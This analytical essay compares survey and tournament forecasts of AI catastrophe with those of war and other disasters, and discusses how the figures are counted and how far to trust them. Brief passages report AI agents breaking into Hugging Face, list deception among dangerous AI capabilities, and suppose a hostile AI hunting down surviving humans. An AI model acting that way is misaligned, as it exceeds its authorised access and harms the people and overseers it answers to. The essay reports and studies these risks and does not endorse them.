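The experts gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If it is slow, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Even the higher estimates are well below those of researchers such as Evan Hubinger, who gave human extinction more than a 10% chance within a decade.

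The median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. AI accounts for about two-thirds of the risk in that case, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow.

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated these shares by dividing each expert's figure for AI by their figure for all causes, then taking the median of those ratios. This can give a different result from dividing the median figure for AI by the median figure for all causes. Suppose three experts give AI 2%, 10% and 20%, and give all causes 4%, 40% and 22%. AI's shares are then 50%, 25% and 91%, and the median share is 50%. But the median figures are 10% for AI and 22% for all causes, and dividing them gives 45%. In the rapid future, both methods give two-thirds.

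In the slow future, a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 30% share of the total risk for AI imply a total of roughly 7%. Without AI, the risk is about 5% in either future, so the experts seem to think that faster progress increases the danger from AI without much changing the danger from everything else. Someone who gave the rapid future a 25% chance and the slow one 75% would put AI's share at a little under half.

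The remaining 5% includes pandemics and every other disaster as well as war. The survey therefore compares AI with all other disasters combined, which is a stricter test than comparing it with war alone.

### Can anyone separate AI from the other causes?

Some experts doubted that it made sense to separate the risk from AI from other risks. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every possible cause of catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right.

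Experts disagree about AI's share of catastrophic risk partly because they count differently. By 2060, armies may use AI as routinely as they now use radio, and a nuclear war that year would almost certainly involve it. An expert who counts every catastrophe in which AI plays some part will put its share close to 100%, while one who counts only catastrophes that would not have happened without AI will put it much lower. Taking the median of their estimates doesn't settle how to count catastrophes with interacting causes.

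### Smaller disasters and failing democracies

The same survey covered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance, AI experts 62% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

Fifty deaths is a very low threshold compared with the toll of war. Organized violence killed that many people about every two hours in 2025. If American investigators had blamed AI for the missile that hit the school in Minab, that strike alone would have passed the threshold. So a superforecaster can think a deadly AI accident is likely and still consider war far more dangerous.

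Harmony also depends on trusted institutions, and the survey has one forecast about them. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which rates countries' democracy, classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert and the median superforecaster expect about the same number in 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada.

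Experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. Rulers using AI against their own citizens would be a form of human conflict, and on these numbers it is considerably more likely than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

### What leaders and strategists worry about

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* is one of the few surveys that rank social division as well as war and AI. The Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, asked people in its network which of 33 risks was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Armed conflict between states got 14% of the votes, polarization 7% and AI 4%. The top choice, with 18%, was "geoeconomic confrontation", which includes sanctions and trade wars.

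When respondents can pick only one answer, the result depends on how the list divides the threats. Misinformation got 7% and weak cybersecurity 3%. Adding both to AI's share gives 14%, the same as armed conflict, although plenty of misinformation and hacking doesn't involve AI. But armed conflict and geoeconomic confrontation together got 32%.

The survey's respondents also rated how severe each risk would be over two years and over ten. Over two years, polarization ranked third, armed conflict fifth and AI thirtieth. Over ten years, AI rose to fifth, polarization fell to ninth and armed conflict dropped out of the top ten. Elsner (2026) reports in *These are the top 10 risks in 2026* that AI's rise was the largest of any risk.

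Geoeconomic confrontation was the only risk that the World Economic Forum's respondents expected to become less severe. Armed conflict fell in the ranking because other risks, many of them environmental, overtook it. The Forum also suggests that AI may have ranked low in the two-year outlook because people saw it as part of other risks, including armed conflict and misinformation. If so, its thirtieth place understates how much respondents worry about AI.

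The World Economic Forum based these rankings on respondents' average scores for severity, from 1 to 7, not on probability, so an unlikely risk could still rank high. The 1,302 respondents answered in August and September 2025, before the United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026.

Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in November and December 2025. More than 40% expected another world war within ten years. Asked for the biggest threat to global prosperity, 30% chose a war between major powers, and 14% chose job losses and disruption from technology such as AI, up from 6% a year earlier. Most respondents (56%) thought AI would be good for world affairs on balance, and 58% expected it to match human abilities at any task by 2036. They were more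 pessimistic about politics, with 44% expecting the current decline of democracy to deepen into a "democratic depression".

If 40% of people in a survey expect a world war, that is the share who think one is more likely than not, which is different from a 40% chance of war. If every respondent thought the chance was 45%, none of them would expect a war. Such answers can also change quickly. The share expecting someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years fell from 48% to 22% in one year.

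### A one in five chance of catastrophe in five years?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming figures. They come from a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, covering 24 kinds of risk from AI between 2025 and 2030. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

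The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and skill at designing weapons. They gave the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance, and the concentration of power 18%. With sensible precautions, they estimated that the top two would fall to about 12% each.

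These figures are much higher than the 1% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, mainly because "catastrophe" covers much smaller events here. An event counts if it causes a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or an equally grave harm to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so a comparable disaster would qualify. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad.

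The risks also overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two risks. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance, would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing that sort of conclusion.

The sample probably also raises the figures. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and they rated only the dangers they knew about. As few as 34 people rated some of the dangers. The experts had no forecasting record to check for accuracy, and 79% came from Europe or North America.

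The study didn't cover war without AI, so it can't show which threat is greater. But several of its leading risks are forms of human conflict. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance of catastrophe from competition between companies or states that rush out unsafe systems, and the weapons and cyberattacks category covers only people who deliberately use AI to do harm.

### Forecasts from 2022 and 2024

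In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent months debating the main dangers to humanity. Rose Hadshar, in an article written with the institute, reports that superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, at 4% from nuclear weapons and 2.13% from AI. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, at 0.5% to 0.01%.

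Superforecasters, however, thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to bring humanity close to extinction, with fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons. A nuclear war could kill billions and still spare remote places, whereas a hostile AI might keep looking for survivors, though some forecasters doubted that it would hunt down people in remote places. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the disagreement about nuclear weapons was largely about nuclear winter, the cold and famine that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun.

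Specialists were more worried about their own subjects than superforecasters were. AI experts gave an AI catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, and nuclear experts gave a nuclear one 8%. AI was the greater danger by these estimates, but superforecasters rated nuclear war higher. The specialist groups were small, with only 30 AI experts and 12 nuclear experts.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in forecasts of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median forecast was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters. The experts also gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

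Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a good record, used a lower threshold in 2024. Seven of its members estimated the chance that various dangers would kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. Their estimates were 23% for war, 12% for a world war specifically, and 10% for AI.

The six forecasters disagreed widely about AI, with estimates of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives low estimates more influence than a simple average does. A simple average would raise the figure for AI to 17% but hardly change the figure for war, because the estimates for war were closer together.

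One event could also count more than once. The forecaster who gave the highest figure for AI assumed that a war fought with AI would qualify. This forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived or 20% if it didn't, which makes 40% overall. In another comment, a forecaster, perhaps the same one, put the chance of a deadly war at 60% if superintelligence arrives, because it would be so destabilising. The same imagined war therefore raises the totals for both AI and war.

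### How the order changes

The table shows these forecasts side by side. Only the two figures within a row are comparable, because not all of the numbers are probabilities.

| Panel | What it judged | War | AI | Greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum network, 2025 | Likeliest global crisis in 2026 (share of votes) | 14% | 4% | War |
| Same network | Severity over two years (rank out of 33) | 5th | 30th | War |
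| Same network | Severity over ten years (rank out of 33) | Below 10th | 5th | AI |
| Samotsvety, 2024 | A million deaths in one year, within ten years | 23% | 10% | War |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 10% of humanity dead, by 2030 | 0.5% (nuclear) | 0.01% | War |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 10% of humanity dead, by 2100 | 4% (nuclear) | 2.13% | War |
| Nuclear and AI experts, each on their own subject, 2022 | 10% of humanity dead, by 2100 | 8% (nuclear) | 12% | AI |
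| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.074% (nuclear) | 0.38% | AI |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | 10% of humanity dead, by 2100 (share of total risk) | About 70% (all causes except AI) | About 30% | Other causes |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% of humanity dead, by 2100 (share of total risk) | About 33% (all causes except AI) | About 67% | AI |

Forecasters rate war as the greater threat in every row about the next few years, and for deaths in the millions. They rate AI as relatively more threatening over longer periods and for the very worst outcomes. This is roughly what one would expect, because war is already killing people and the most dangerous AI systems don't exist yet. Which threat ranks higher for a catastrophe by 2100 depends on whom one asks and how fast AI improves.

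The last two rows don't separate war from other causes, but the 2022 superforecasters' estimates give a rough way to do so. Nuclear weapons made up about two-thirds of the risk they assigned to nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters together. If the same proportion holds for the 2026 panel, the chance of a catastrophic war is a little over 3% whether AI progress is slow or rapid. War would then be a greater threat than AI if progress is slow (about 3% versus 2%) and a much smaller one if it is rapid (about 3% versus 10%).

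### What the public fears

The public seems more worried than experts about nuclear war and less worried about AI. Williams and colleagues found that the American public put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 10%, twice the experts' figure. In the 2026 survey, the public rated a deadly AI accident little more than half as likely as AI experts did.

Few pollsters ask about both dangers in the same way. When YouGov did so in April 2023, about two-thirds of Americans were concerned that nuclear weapons or a world war could end the human race, and just under half were concerned that AI could. Fear of AI may well have grown since then. In the September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI likely to threaten humanity's survival, but they were answering a different question.

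The Munich Security Index, an annual poll for a conference on international security, covers more countries. For the latest edition, people in 11 countries rated 32 risks (GZERO Media, 2026). Respondents in the G7 group of rich democracies ranked cyberattacks first, economic crisis second and disinformation from enemies third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference* (2026). AI was listed as a separate risk but wasn't in the top three. However, hostile governments use both cyberattacks and disinformation against other countries, and AI can make both easier.

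Americans also take the risk of civil war or political violence much more seriously than they did a year earlier, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2026* (2026).

### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but some short-range questions from the 2022 tournament now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines 38 of them. Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

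The superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, which is a good reason to suspect that their 2022 figures for AI catastrophe were too low. But it isn't conclusive, because an AI that is better at mathematics is not necessarily more likely to kill people. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. People who did well on these questions were about as worried about the long-term dangers as people who did badly.

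Specialists in war have a mixed record too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 and checked them up to 25 years later. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) reports that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. It also reports that the specialists' advantage in the scores would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war before 2022.

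Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the matter either. One forecaster might give a catastrophe by then a 5% chance and another 15%. If none occurs, that outcome favours the first forecaster by only about 1.1 to 1, because the first thought it 95% likely and the second 85%.

The tournament's organisers tried to get round this by rewarding people who could predict what other forecasters would say. The forecasters who did this best were less worried about AI. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 3% chance, compared with 12% for the whole group. But that top fifth was five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters may have scored well simply because they are a small group who know one another's opinions.

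The choice of panel can affect a forecast more than anything else. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The first figure is more than 160 times the second, so an organiser could get almost any median in between by inviting a few more people from either side.

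People who already fear a danger are more likely to study it, which may be why both nuclear and AI specialists give higher figures than superforecasters. Comparing answers from one panel is therefore safer than comparing AI experts' views on AI with nuclear experts' views on war. The 2026 survey uses one panel for both figures, but its members are AI experts, who know less about the wars and pandemics that make up the rest of the total. They also answered a month before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and some might give higher figures now.

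### Where forecasters would spend the money

The tournament's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as one from AI, yet when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the main dangers, they gave AI the largest share. They also gave AI the largest share of 100 new researchers' time. But when asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet, they ended up putting nuclear weapons first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI risk as underfunded compared with nuclear risk, which governments and charities already spend money on.

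For nuclear war, the forecasts are detailed enough to estimate what the money would buy. Williams and colleagues asked about a secure network through which the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could talk in a crisis. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by a quarter, and that $500 million spent on promoting it would raise its chance of happening from 15% to 25%. The expected reduction in risk is then

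*5% × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.125%*

If a catastrophe kills at least 10 million people, that is at least 12,500 lives saved on average, or about $40,000 per life. The superforecasters estimated a 1% risk, a 15% cut, and a rise from 10% to 18% in the chance of getting the network. The same calculation then gives about 1,200 lives, or more than $400,000 per life.

Multiplying medians like this is crude, but the tenfold gap between the two answers is real, and both answers came from people considering the same policy and the same weapons. There is no comparable calculation for AI. Saeri and colleagues found that experts expect sensible precautions to almost halve the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, but didn't ask them which precautions would work or what those would cost.
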